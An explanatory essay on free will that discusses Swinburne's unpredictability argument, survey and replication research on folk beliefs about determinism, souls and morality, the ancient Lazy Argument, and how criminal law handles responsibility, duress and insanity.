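Swinburne's case that neuroscientists will never reliably predict hard moral decisions rests partly on the contrast with mechanics and partly on the difficulty of measuring beliefs and desires. A theory of such decisions would have to measure their strength, which affects what someone does but which she can't put a number on. A patient may know that one pain is worse than another without being able to say whether it is twice as bad. Betting odds don't reliably measure belief either. A man might risk £10 at three to one but insist on better than four to one before risking £100, although he is no less confident.

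Neuroscientists also can't match each belief with its own brain event. Someone who believes that a thing is square must also believe that it has four sides. If these beliefs always corresponded to separate brain events, a surgeon could remove the belief about four sides and leave the belief that the thing is square, which Swinburne thinks makes no sense. But the two beliefs can't always correspond to the same event, because someone can believe that a thing has four sides without believing that it is square. He concludes that only a person's whole mental state corresponds to anything in the brain. Each law in the theory would then have to cover an enormous combination of beliefs, desires and neurons.

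Suppose a woman is deciding how to vote. She has views about each party's policies, likes one candidate, dislikes another, and has feelings about how her parents voted. Nobody, including her, has ever been in exactly this state before. A neuroscientist may have studied someone in a similar state, but has no general rule for working out how the differences between the two states will affect her vote. Swinburne thinks that a prediction based on the similar case would be less than 50 per cent likely to be true.

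That figure can't be right if she has only two candidates to choose from and is certain to vote for one of them. At least one of the two must have a probability of half or more, so a forecaster who can tell which is more likely will be right at least half the time. Forecasters can also predict how most loyal voters will vote from party loyalty alone, without knowing anything like a person's total state. Swinburne can answer that loyal voters are not facing a hard decision, but then his claim applies only to people who are evenly divided, whose choices we would expect to be hard to predict whether or not they have souls.

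The argument also assumes that a useful theory would consist of laws we can write down, each supported by previous cases of the same kind. But prediction does not always require such laws. A computer can learn from thousands of examples to recognise a face it has never seen, without anyone stating a law about faces. Swinburne himself describes researchers in 2008 who could tell from brain activity which of a large set of new pictures someone was looking at. He expects this kind of success to continue with images, words and simple movements, and thinks that drugs may change the strength of desires enough to change the number of people who act in a certain way. He denies that any of this will let us predict what a particular person will do when her desires and values conflict. He may be right, but the fact that her state is unique is not enough to show it.

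Swinburne accepts that a decision too complicated to predict might still be determined. Like Campbell and O'Connor, he relies on how decisions seem to us. He concludes that hard decisions have no cause because they seem to have none, and he holds that things are probably as they seem unless we have evidence against it. But the woman's vote might feel the same to her whether or not something in her brain had determined it, and the same is true of Ralph's move to New York.

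If Swinburne's pessimism about prediction is justified, evidence for the soul is also harder to find. To show that a voter's soul had affected a hard decision, neuroscientists would need to know how likely she was to vote each way if only her brain had been at work. If they can never work that out, the evidence would have to come from smaller events, such as a synapse that released its transmitter more often than expected.

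## What people believe about free will and souls, and how it affects them

Swinburne holds that hard decisions probably have no cause because they seem to have none. Psychologists can check whether they seem that way to most people. Other philosophers also make claims about what most people think. Many incompatibilists present their view as common sense, while many compatibilists say that ordinary talk of choice and blame does not assume that determinism is false. Since 2005, researchers have tested these claims by describing deterministic worlds to ordinary people and asking whether anyone in them acts freely.

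### Jeremy, Jill and Bill

Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues ran some of the earliest surveys of this kind. In one, participants imagine that scientists have discovered all the laws of nature and built a supercomputer that can deduce everything that will happen from these laws and the present state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, report that 76 per cent of participants judged that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83 per cent that he was morally responsible. Answers were similar in versions where Jeremy instead went jogging or saved a child from a burning building.

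Another of the team's stories describes a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same initial conditions, with the same laws, and always unfolds in the same way. Each time, a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace. Participants are thus told the result of an exact rewind in advance. Across the team's three descriptions of determinism, between 65 and 85 per cent of participants typically said that the person acted freely and was responsible. If they understood the stories, most of them think that someone can make the same choice on every rewind and still be free.

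Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different result in 2007. They described a deterministic Universe A and an indeterministic Universe B, and 90 per cent of participants thought that B was more like ours. They asked one group whether a person in Universe A could be fully responsible for what he does, and 84 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and murders his wife and children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible. Each person answered only one of these questions, but if the two groups were alike, at least 56 per cent of people would accept both answers (84 + 72 − 100), which contradict each other.

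Nichols and Knobe suggested that people's emotional reaction to Bill's crime influences their judgement. That does not explain Nahmias's results, since going jogging provokes no outrage. A later meta-analysis of 30 studies also concluded that emotion may have little effect on such answers. Nahmias thinks the problem lies in the abstract question instead. He and Dylan Murray argued in 2014 that many people who deny responsibility in deterministic worlds have misunderstood determinism. They take it to mean that a person's thoughts and wishes play no part in what he does. Anyone who pictures determinism this way, as in d'Holbach's example of the swimmer, is answering a question about fatalism.

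### Whether people take in the determinism

People can also seem to be compatibilists because they have misunderstood determinism. Someone who says that Jeremy robbed the bank freely is a compatibilist only if she accepts that the past and the laws of nature determined that he would. According to *Forget the Folk* (Clark, Winegard and Baumeister 2019), between 10 and 60 per cent of participants fail the comprehension questions about determinism in the studies that report a figure. Some of those who pass have presumably guessed.

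Nadelhoffer and his colleagues suspected that people who can repeat what the story says may still picture Jeremy as someone who could surprise the computer. Each participant read one of twelve stories, based on either the supercomputer or the repeating universe. In some the agent robbed a bank, in some he saved a child, and in others the story mentioned no particular act. In half of the stories the agent was a robot instead of a human. The researchers excluded 88 people who misreported what the story said about determinism, leaving 1,296.

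Participants then rated how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the agent would do something different from what the story specified. The only answer that fits the story is zero. Yet 50 per cent of those who read about a particular act gave a higher figure, as did 64 per cent of those who read an abstract version. Those who gave a higher figure were more likely to say that the agent had free will, especially when the agent was human. Participants also attributed much less free will to robots and were less likely to expect them to depart from the story. So people seem to assume that human beings in particular, rather than the universe in general, could depart from what the story specified. Two-thirds of participants said that the scenario they had read was not possible.

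Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that surveys of this kind are not reliable evidence that common sense is compatibilist. Some of their questions support this conclusion less well than others. They counted it as a misreading if someone agreed that Jeremy had the ability to change his mind, or that it was possible for him to do something else. But a compatibilist who thinks that abilities are dispositions could agree to both without misunderstanding anything. The question about chance is better, because even that compatibilist should think there is no chance of the computer being wrong. Still, someone who distrusts machines in general might set the slider at 3 even after reading that this one is perfect. Many participants answered zero, so the objection that people misread the story does not apply to them, though on average they were less willing to say that the agent had free will.

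### The wish to hold people responsible

Clark and colleagues doubt that ordinary people have any settled view of free will. They compare surveys on the subject to asking people about soul mates. In a 2011 poll, 73 per cent of Americans under 45 said they believed in soul mates, but their answers may come more from romantic films than from any theory about whether soul mates need immaterial souls. Similarly, they argue, people want to keep holding one another responsible, and will say that free will is compatible with whatever the experimenter describes if that lets them do so.

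They tested this by changing details that should make no difference to whether determinism and free will are compatible. Participants asked to consider that our own universe might be deterministic gave more compatibilist answers than those who were not. People who read a description of free will before one of determinism were more likely to call the two compatible than people who read them in the reverse order, but only when the descriptions had moral significance. In another study, participants gave less compatibilist answers after reading a passage arguing that moral responsibility could survive without free will. Participants even said that immaterial souls were compatible with scientific determinism, and those who believed in souls said so most strongly.

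The study with the reassuring passage is the best evidence of a motive, because the passage removed the threat to responsibility but left determinism in place. Nahmias's data also fit the idea. Participants judged Jeremy free whether he robbed the bank, jogged or saved the child, but the robbery was the only case in which most of them said he could have refrained. However, later replication attempts have not consistently supported the claim that people believe in free will because they want to uphold responsibility. Such a motive would also not show that their answer is wrong, since people can want to believe something true.

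Clark and colleagues suspect philosophers of the same thing. Nichols had noted that, of twenty major early modern philosophers, none of those who rejected determinism was a compatibilist. Clark and colleagues infer that philosophers who accepted determinism may have adopted compatibilism to preserve the idea that people are responsible for their actions. A more ordinary explanation is that philosophers who thought determinism false had less reason to work out whether people could be free if it were true.

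### What people say free will is

People rarely mention determinism when psychologists ask them what free will means. In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung (2025) reviewed 18 articles, published between 2008 and 2020, covering 36 studies and 10,176 participants. In one study, 65 per cent of 180 American students described free will as making a choice, 33 per cent mentioned acting on one's desires, and 29 per cent mentioned being free from internal or external constraints. Most people in a later study thought that free will develops over a lifetime and that a person can lose it, for instance through coercion or brain damage. Even inmates of American juvenile detention centres and jails believed strongly in free will, scoring 76 and 79 per cent of the maximum respectively.

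The review also covers experiments in which neuroscientists interfere with a choice. In a study of 44 American students, 86 per cent credited a person with free will when neuroscientists predicted her choice, but 23 per cent did when they manipulated it. This supports compatibilists who say that Professor Plum's case changes when someone presses a button in his brain. It doesn't show that people are compatibilists, because a choice may be predictable without being determined.

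Lam and Yeung conclude that people, or at least educated Americans, think of free will as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires without coercion. They call the findings about determinism inconclusive. They left out the experimental philosophy that Nahmias, Nichols and Knobe began, so their conclusion cannot show which of those results is right. They could establish the participants' country for 33 studies, 29 of which drew participants from the United States.

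When researchers force a choice between definitions, most people pick a demanding one. Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Piercing the Smoke Screen*, offered 190 Americans two accounts of free will. On one, it is the ability to make different choices, but only if something leading up to the choice had been different. On the other, it is the ability to make different choices even if everything leading up to the choice had been exactly the same. The second amounts to passing the exact rewind test, and 79.5 per cent chose it. (In a breakdown of the answers by religion, the share was lower, at 128 of 187 people, but still more than two-thirds.)

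This is some evidence for incompatibilism, but less than it seems. David Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 900 Americans and 900 Singaporeans, and 86 per cent of the Americans and 92 per cent of the Singaporeans accepted both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition. Lam and Yeung describe such beliefs as logically inconsistent. People who hold them may also never have needed to choose between the definitions, because nobody can rewind events in daily life. If so, a survey that forces a choice may partly create the opinion it records.

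### Whether free will needs a soul

Wisniewski's survey is the strongest evidence that people connect free will with souls. Most participants believed in dualism (76 per cent of the Americans and 88 per cent of the Singaporeans), and most thought that free will requires an immaterial soul (77 and 83 per cent). Singaporeans were also much more likely than Americans to believe in determinism (59 against 31 per cent). At least 47 per cent of the Singaporeans must therefore have believed in both determinism and souls, as Leibniz did.

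Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle tested the connection in 2014 without asking about it in general terms. As Brown University describes their first experiment, 197 online volunteers each read about one agent who broke rules on seven occasions. The agent was one of the following:

- a normal human;
- an "akratic" human, who could not use his thoughts to control his actions;
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body;
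- an artificial intelligence in a human body;
- an advanced robot.

The volunteers rated how much blame the agent deserved, then said whether it could choose and form intentions, and whether it had a soul. They generally thought that the akratic human had a soul but not free will, and the cyborg had free will but not a soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most. The best predictors of their judgments about free will and blame were whether they thought the agent could choose and act intentionally, and whether they thought it was free from other people's control.

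The second experiment used 124 new volunteers, 68 per cent of whom said they believed in souls. Whether an agent had a soul contributed only 7 per cent to predicting whether volunteers thought it had free will, and nothing to predicting how much they blamed it. If 77 per cent of Americans really applied the rule that free will needs a soul, the volunteers should have tended to say that the cyborg had no free will.

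The way researchers ask the question probably explains much of the conflict. When Monroe and Malle asked 39 people what a being would need in order to have free will, 81 per cent mentioned choice and 28 per cent mentioned a soul. Many more people will agree that a soul is necessary when a questionnaire suggests it. People tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them, and Lam and Yeung think this is one of the biases that may affect most of the studies they reviewed. The cyborg has its own drawback, since volunteers may not reason about science fiction as they do about their neighbours.

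In 2018, Andrew Vonasch and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the results. In their experiments, a minority of participants thought that someone without a soul would have less free will, because they believed that such a person would be less able to make conscious decisions. This belief accounted for 83 per cent of the difference that a soul made to judgements of free will, and the rest was not statistically significant. The findings suggest that someone who became convinced that a brain can make conscious decisions on its own could stop believing in souls and still believe in free will.

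Murray and his colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in free will also believed more strongly in dualism, with a correlation of 0.395. But the participants who chose the compatibilist definition were no less dualist than the rest, averaging 5.13 out of 7 on the dualism scale against 4.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same study, 61 per cent of Christians chose the incompatibilist definition, compared with 76 per cent of everyone else. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the demand for an undetermined will came from Christianity, along with the soul, as some writers claim.

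### Reading that free will is an illusion

Smilansky fears for morality if people learn that they lack free will, whereas Caruso expects them to become more humane. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to support Smilansky. In the first, some students read a passage from Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* arguing that free will is an illusion, while others read a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. They all then did mental arithmetic on a computer that would show the answer to each problem unless they pressed a key to stop it. In the second, students read statements for or against free will, took a test and paid themselves a dollar for every answer they had got right. In both experiments, those who had read that there is no free will cheated more.

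Other psychologists soon reported further effects. In 2009 Roy Baumeister and colleagues had 64 people read sentences about free will, sentences about determinism or neutral sentences, and then asked how likely they were to help in six situations. Those who read about determinism said they were less likely to help. Other experiments linked deterministic messages to aggression, prejudice and conformity. Azim Shariff and colleagues found that such messages also made people less keen on retributive punishment, as Caruso would hope. Vohs and Schooler warned that denying free will might provide "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes".

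Researchers then repeated the experiments and often found no effect. The Open Science Collaboration, a large project to replicate published psychology, did not reproduce the effect on cheating. Monroe and colleagues found in 2017 that weakening belief in free will had no effect on moral behaviour, blame or decisions about punishment. Nadelhoffer and another team found in 2020 that people's beliefs were harder to shift reliably than earlier work had implied, and that the link with cheating was just as doubtful.

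One of these replications suggests that a passage can weaken people's belief in free will without changing their behaviour. People usually slow down after making a mistake, and in 2013 Davide Rigoni and colleagues reported that they slowed down less after reading Crick's passage against free will. In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (2020), Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 400 students. The students pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, ignoring which side of the screen it appeared on. They did this before and after reading, half of them Crick's passage against free will and half his control passage. Those who read the passage against free will reported less belief in it, but slowed down after their mistakes just as much as the others. For technical reasons the researchers tested one group after the other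 instead of assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. But their sample was much larger than Rigoni's, and they had published their plan in advance.

### Pooling 145 experiments

A meta-analysis published in 2022 combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, that had tried to change people's belief in free will or determinism. Including unpublished work matters because journals tend to prefer positive results. The meta-analysis measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people typically differ. An effect of −0.29 on belief in free will means that the average reader of a message against free will had a weaker belief in it than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

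| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correcting for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

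Messages against free will change what people say they believe, though not by much. Some experiments compared them with messages in favour of free will. When the comparison was a neutral text, the drop in belief was only 0.18. The drop was also smaller when researchers measured belief at the end of a session instead of straight after the reading, so the effect seems to fade within the hour.

The figure for antisocial behaviour seems to support Vohs and Schooler, but selective publication has probably inflated it. A small study gives a statistically significant result only if it happens to find a large effect, so if researchers publish mainly significant results, the small studies in print will exaggerate the effect. The analysts found the pattern this would produce, with smaller experiments tending to report effects and larger ones tending to report none. The average effect on antisocial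 behaviour was 0.50 in published studies and 0.15 in unpublished ones. The last column of the table estimates what a very large study would find. The analysts warn that they had too few studies of cheating, conformity and punishment to make those three corrections reliable, but they had more for antisocial behaviour as a whole.

The analysts also tested whether the significant results, taken together, looked like the results of real effects. Across 49 experiments they found weak evidence that at least one effect was real, and in the main analysis that evidence disappeared when they removed the single most significant result. Restricting the test to experiments that had demonstrably lowered belief did not strengthen the evidence. They concluded that the evidence for an effect was insufficient, but did not claim to have proved that there is none.

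There was already reason to doubt the cheating results. Published experiments on cheating found an average effect of 0.69, more than twice the 0.29 by which messages against free will reduce belief in it. If the messages work by weakening the belief, we would expect conduct to change less than belief, because many other things affect whether a student cheats.

### Dualism and helping

Perhaps the belief matters, but reading a few pages changes it too little to have noticeable effects. Genschow (2023), who had worked on the meta-analysis, explored this possibility in *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*. Instead of trying to change people's beliefs, he measured what they already believed and how helpful they were or said they would be, in five studies with 1,467 participants. The table gives the correlations with helping.

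| Study | Participants | How Genschow measured helping | Free will | Determinism | Dualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | Likelihood of helping in ten situations | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 359 | Hours offered to a researcher who needed volunteers | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 253 | Hours offered to a student raising her siblings after their parents' death | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 251 | The same as in study 3 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
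| 5 | 249 | How often people said they had helped others in the past | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| All | 1,467 | | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The pooled correlation between belief in free will and helping is 0.14, which is just large enough to be statistically significant. The correlation for dualism is significantly larger, at 0.26. Even so, differences in belief in dualism account for about 7 per cent of the differences in helping (0.26 squared), and differences in belief in free will for about 2 per cent. When Genschow compared people who gave similar answers on the other scales, dualism remained the most consistent predictor of helping. He suggests that people who believe in immortal souls may help others because they think doing so is good for their own souls.

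The fourth study counts against this explanation. It used the same story as the third and found no significant correlation between helping and any of the beliefs. Genschow thinks the questionnaire about fate, science and chance that he placed at the start may have reduced the correlation between helping and dualism. This study was also the only one to measure religiosity, which correlated strongly with belief in dualism (0.64) but not with helping (−0.02). If concern for the soul made people generous, we would expect religious people to be more generous too.

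The fifth study is also odd because belief in determinism predicted past helping better than anything else did, although the earlier experiments were based on the theory that it makes people less helpful. Belief in free will and belief in determinism were also surprisingly strongly correlated in the last three studies, where Genschow recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.60, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 in the first two studies. A likely reason is that some participants agreed with nearly everything. People who tick "agree" for free will, determinism and souls, and "often" for every kind of help, raise the correlations whatever they believe or do. Without the fifth study, the average correlation with helping, weighted by sample size, falls to about 0.17 for dualism and 0.08 for free will.

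Four of the five studies asked people what they would do and one asked what they remembered doing, so none observed anyone helping. People who like to think well of themselves may exaggerate in either case. Even an accurate correlation would not show that believing in dualism makes people help. Genschow points out that helping might instead lead people to believe in dualism. Something else, such as a particular upbringing, might encourage both.

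His correlations do help to explain why the experiments could have missed a real effect. Suppose that belief in free will does cause helping, and that the pooled correlation of 0.14 is entirely due to this. A message that lowers the belief by 0.29 standard deviations should then lower helping by about 0.29 × 0.14, or 0.04 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small, an experimenter would need about this many people in each group:

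*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04² = 9,800

The messages against free will lower belief in dualism by about as much as they lower belief in free will, so the same experiments indirectly test Genschow's theory. Given his correlation of 0.26, an experimenter would need about 2,800 people in each group to detect the predicted effect, and no experiment in this field comes close. But this defence of the belief's importance also implies that the effect is small. If it is as small as 0.04, a few dozen students could have revealed it in 2008 only by luck, and a popular book denying free will would do very little harm.

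A whole society that stopped believing in free will might still change in ways that no laboratory can reproduce. Smilansky's fear and Caruso's hope are about such a society, whereas participants in these experiments read for a few minutes, remain surrounded by people who praise and blame them, and on average still believe in free will afterwards.

### Mood, forgiveness and punishment

Research since 2025 has turned towards how belief in free will affects people's feelings. *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people who believe in it more strongly feel better in everyday life, and that encouraging the belief in an experiment may increase positive feelings. That increase may not come from the belief itself, because reading that you are in charge of your life may cheer you up whether or not it changes your view of free will. Earlier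 surveys in Lam and Yeung's review also link the belief to greater life satisfaction and better performance at work. In Genschow's data, however, it went with a better mood in the first study (0.24) and a slightly worse mood in the fourth (−0.13), and had almost no relation to mood in the other three.

Belief in free will is also linked to less attractive attitudes. People who hold it strongly are more likely to blame victims for their misfortunes and to blame others for being obese or mentally ill. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* extends the link with punishment far beyond the American samples that dominate the field. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one culture, but the causation could run in either direction. People who are keen to punish may come to believe in free will because it justifies punishment, as Clark and colleagues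 would predict.

The same article cites experiments by Walton and colleagues in which undermining belief in free will made people more forgiving of themselves and others, and reduced their hatred of wrongdoers. In an essay that Rationale (2026) reprinted from The Conversation, researchers similarly report that people who encounter the case against free will keep their sense of accountability, and that "what falls away is the cruelty we attach to responsibility". If this is right, these people have separated treating others as answerable from wanting them to suffer, as Strawson's critics wanted to do.

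The result suits Caruso's argument very well, which is a reason to examine it closely. The 2022 meta-analysis, which covered work up to 2019, found an effect on punishment in the same direction, but it was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Studies in this field also keep citing old findings after the evidence for them has weakened. *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, a 2026 study of a Venezuelan sample, still introduces the subject by citing findings that texts arguing against free will increase cheating or reduce helping, and so does the 44-country study. Other teams will have to reproduce the findings on forgiveness in samples large enough to detect a small effect before they count as strong evidence.

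## What the positions change in deliberation, blame and punishment

Experiments on cheating and forgiveness measure how people react when told that free will is an illusion, not whether the claim should change what anyone does. To see what each position would change, suppose that the society's treasurer, Ruth, takes £20,000 in cash from its safe. In one version, she is a competent adult with debts who plans the theft for a month. In another, a stranger has threatened to kill her son unless she takes the money. In a third, a psychotic illness has convinced her that the banknotes are poisonous, and she takes them to save the members' lives.

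### Whether Ruth has any reason to deliberate

The night before the planned theft, Ruth has not quite made up her mind. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature already settle what she will do, so she may wonder why she should lose sleep over it. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the Lazy Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. His example is a sick man wondering whether to call a doctor:

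1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus replied that some fated events depend on others. Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Likewise, a man may be fated to recover because a doctor treats him, and then he is also fated to call the doctor. Cicero's translator calls such events "condestinate".

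The mistake comes from an ambiguity in "whether or not". The phrase may mean only that the man is in fact going to recover, so nothing he actually does will prevent it, or it may mean that he would recover even if he did not call the doctor. Only the second claim would make the call pointless, and it does not follow from fate or from determinism. If Ruth leaves the money in the safe, it will probably be because she thought about the members who trusted her, and without that thought she would have taken it.

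Chrysippus's reply shows that effort can make a difference, but not that Ruth is free. Cicero reports that Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, dropped the Lazy Argument for a better one. Carneades argued that if everything happens through earlier causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. He concluded that not everything happens by fate, because something is in our power. This is close to the Consequence Argument, and examples about doctors and wrestlers do not answer it.

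A free will sceptic can accept both Carneades's first step and Chrysippus's reply. To deliberate sensibly, Ruth needs to believe that what she does depends on what she decides, and she must not already know what she will decide. A libertarian would add that both decisions are open, even given everything about her up to now, while a compatibilist would add that nothing would stop her from carrying out either one. Neither addition gives her a new reason for or against stealing, and she still has to weigh her debts against the members' trust and the risk of prison.

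Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, think that free will as we ordinarily understand it is an illusion, but that anyone who resolves to do nothing for this reason will eventually get up and make a sandwich. That is true, but it shows only that people will go on acting, whereas Chrysippus explains why they have reason to.

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient critic of the Stoics, gave a more practical version of the Lazy Argument. He argued that it is safer not to believe in determinism, because we cannot be sure it is true, and if we believe it wrongly, we may become lazy and fail to do good things we could have done. But determinism gives nobody a reason to be lazy, so it is safer to correct the people who think it does.

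Having a soul would make no difference to whether deliberation is worthwhile. If Ruth's soul does her thinking, the thinking still affects what she does, whether or not the soul follows strict laws. Her effort would be pointless only if something were bound to happen whatever she did, as in the legend of Oedipus, and it would then be pointless with or without a soul.

### Answering, reforming and deserving

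Once she is caught, Ruth may still offer determinism as an excuse. The University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* quotes an anecdote from the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius in which a slave makes a similar excuse. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, was whipping him for theft, and the slave said that he had been fated to steal. "Yes, and that you should be beaten," Zeno replied. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that fate excuses thieves but not the people who punish them. It does not show that the beating was just, since fate might excuse both men.

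Whether it was just depends on the kind of responsibility we mean. We may mean that Ruth should answer for what she did by explaining it and, if she has no good explanation, by apologising and making amends. We may mean that holding her to account is useful because it protects the society and may change her. Or we may mean basic desert, in which case she would deserve blame "just because she has performed the action", as Pereboom puts it in a passage Caruso quotes in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*.

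| | Planned theft | Theft under threat | Theft under delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for it | Ruth owes the members an explanation and the money | She can explain, and her explanation is a good one | She cannot give a sensible explanation until she recovers |
| Protection and reform | Keep her away from the accounts and try to change her | Protect her and her son from the stranger | Treat her illness |
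| Basic desert | Most compatibilists and libertarians say she deserves blame, and sceptics say she does not | Little or no blame | No blame |

The positions disagree mainly about whether the Ruth who planned her theft deserves blame in the basic sense. Compatibilists are themselves divided on this, since some reject basic desert or explain desert by the good that our practice of blaming does. A libertarian thinks Ruth deserves blame only if her choice was undetermined, or came from a character she formed through earlier undetermined choices. Nobody checks this before blaming a thief, so the libertarian has to rely on a general belief that normal adults choose in this way.

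Cicero reports an early form of the disagreement. Some of Chrysippus's opponents argued that if earlier causes produce our desires, then neither our desires nor our actions are in our power, and praise, blame, honours and punishments are not just. Chrysippus answered by comparing a person to a roller. Someone who pushes a roller starts it moving but does not give it the ability to roll, which comes from its own shape. In the same way, the sight of the open safe prompts Ruth, but whether she gives in depends on what she is like. Chrysippus called the prompt an "auxiliary and proximate" cause, not a "perfect and principal" one.

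The comparison helps to explain why we excuse Ruth when the stranger threatens her son. Almost any parent would have stolen under such a threat, so the theft tells us very little about her. A sceptic will point out that a roller did not give itself its shape, and that Ruth did not choose to be the sort of person who gives in to the temptation of an open safe. Compatibilists accept this but deny that it matters to her responsibility, as they do when they reject the second step of Strawson's Basic Argument.

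The disagreement matters more in practice when blame would do no good. While Ruth still has the money, everyone can agree that the members should confront her. Now suppose she has repaid it, changed completely and moved to another country, where nobody will ever hear of the theft. A compatibilist or libertarian who believes in basic desert may think it fitting for her to keep feeling some guilt. The sceptic sees no value in her guilt unless it helps her or someone else. P. F. Strawson thought we could not give up resentment permanently, whereas Pereboom thinks sadness and disappointment could serve the same purpose.

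### What a criminal court asks

Theft, like most serious crimes, requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. In England, a thief must dishonestly take someone else's property and intend to deprive them of it permanently. American courts have similar rules. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and said he thought they had been abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

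Stephen Morse, an American law professor and psychologist, thinks that courts never ask whether a defendant had free will in the philosophers' sense. According to Morse (2007), in *The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology*, the law treats a person as someone who forms intentions from beliefs and desires. A person is legally responsible if she has a general capacity to understand good reasons and be guided by them, even if she did not use it at the time. Ruth ignored excellent reasons for leaving the money alone, but her careful planning shows that she could understand and respond to reasons.

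Morse thinks the law's main excuses are compulsion and a lack of this capacity. He distinguishes two kinds of compulsion. If a stronger person seizes my arm and forces it against someone's head, I have not acted. If a gunman threatens to kill me unless I do what he says, I act intentionally and quite rationally, but refusing may be too much to expect of me. Ruth's theft under threat belongs to the second kind. English courts would accept her defence of duress only if the threat was of death or serious injury and a reasonably firm person might also have given in. They do not accept duress as a defence to murder, even though a murderer's fear may be just as great. This exception would make no sense if duress were a test of whether someone's will was free.

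Cases of internal compulsion are harder. Morse points out that addicts and compulsive gamblers act intentionally to satisfy their cravings, although we may decide to excuse some of them. Judges have long worried about how far such excuses would extend. *The Big Minority View* (Logan and Prescott, 2025) quotes John Gibson, chief justice of Pennsylvania, who accepted in 1846 that "an unseen ligament pressing on the mind" might draw someone to an act he could not avoid, but warned that this excuse would destroy social order if juries generally allowed it.

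The usual test of insanity comes from the English case of Daniel M'Naghten in 1843. A defendant meets it if, because of a disease of the mind, he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. Ruth passes this test if she believes that she is removing poison. An English court could then send her to hospital, order supervision or discharge her. She might instead know that the notes are harmless and belong to the members, but take them because she believes the devil has ordered her to and that she has no choice. *R v Keal* (2022) concerned a man who attacked members of his family during a psychotic episode and said that the devil had told him to. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant who knew his act was wrong cannot plead insanity on the ground that he believed he had no choice.

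Some American states go further. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the US Supreme Court allowed Kansas to convict a mentally ill defendant who had the intention the crime requires, even if his illness kept him from knowing that his act was morally wrong. Some reformers would disregard mental disability altogether in judging guilt. *Insanity, Disability and Responsibility* objects that this would punish people for acts that did not come from their authentic values, wishes or desires. This argument is close to Frankfurt's reason for excusing the unwilling addict.

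German courts ask similar questions. *Free will beyond confusion* (Schleim, 2026) describes German law as holding people responsible once they reach the age of criminal responsibility, unless, for example, an illness impairs their insight or control. A brain tumour does not by itself excuse a defendant, because many people with tumours commit no crimes. Experts have to say how far the tumour affected the defendant's thinking and control.

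All this supports Morse's claim about the tests that courts apply. A libertarian judge, a compatibilist and a sceptic could direct the jury in Ruth's trial in the same words. It is less clear whether the law as a whole rests on a belief in free will. Morse (2008) acknowledges in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology* that lawyers commonly treat free will as foundational. The judgment in Morissette's case compares the demand for a guilty mind to "belief in freedom of the human will". Logan and Prescott quote a Supreme Court opinion that the law "assumes the freedom of the will as a working hypothesis". That opinion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1937 case was about whether a federal tax coerced states into providing unemployment benefits, not about criminal guilt.

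*Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control* reports another doubt, raised by Adam Kolber. No statute or case explicitly holds that people who are rational but unfree are responsible. The lawmakers who wrote the tests centuries ago may have assumed that anyone who was rational was also free in the libertarian sense, and so seen no need to mention free will. If so, its absence from the tests is not evidence that the law could do without it.

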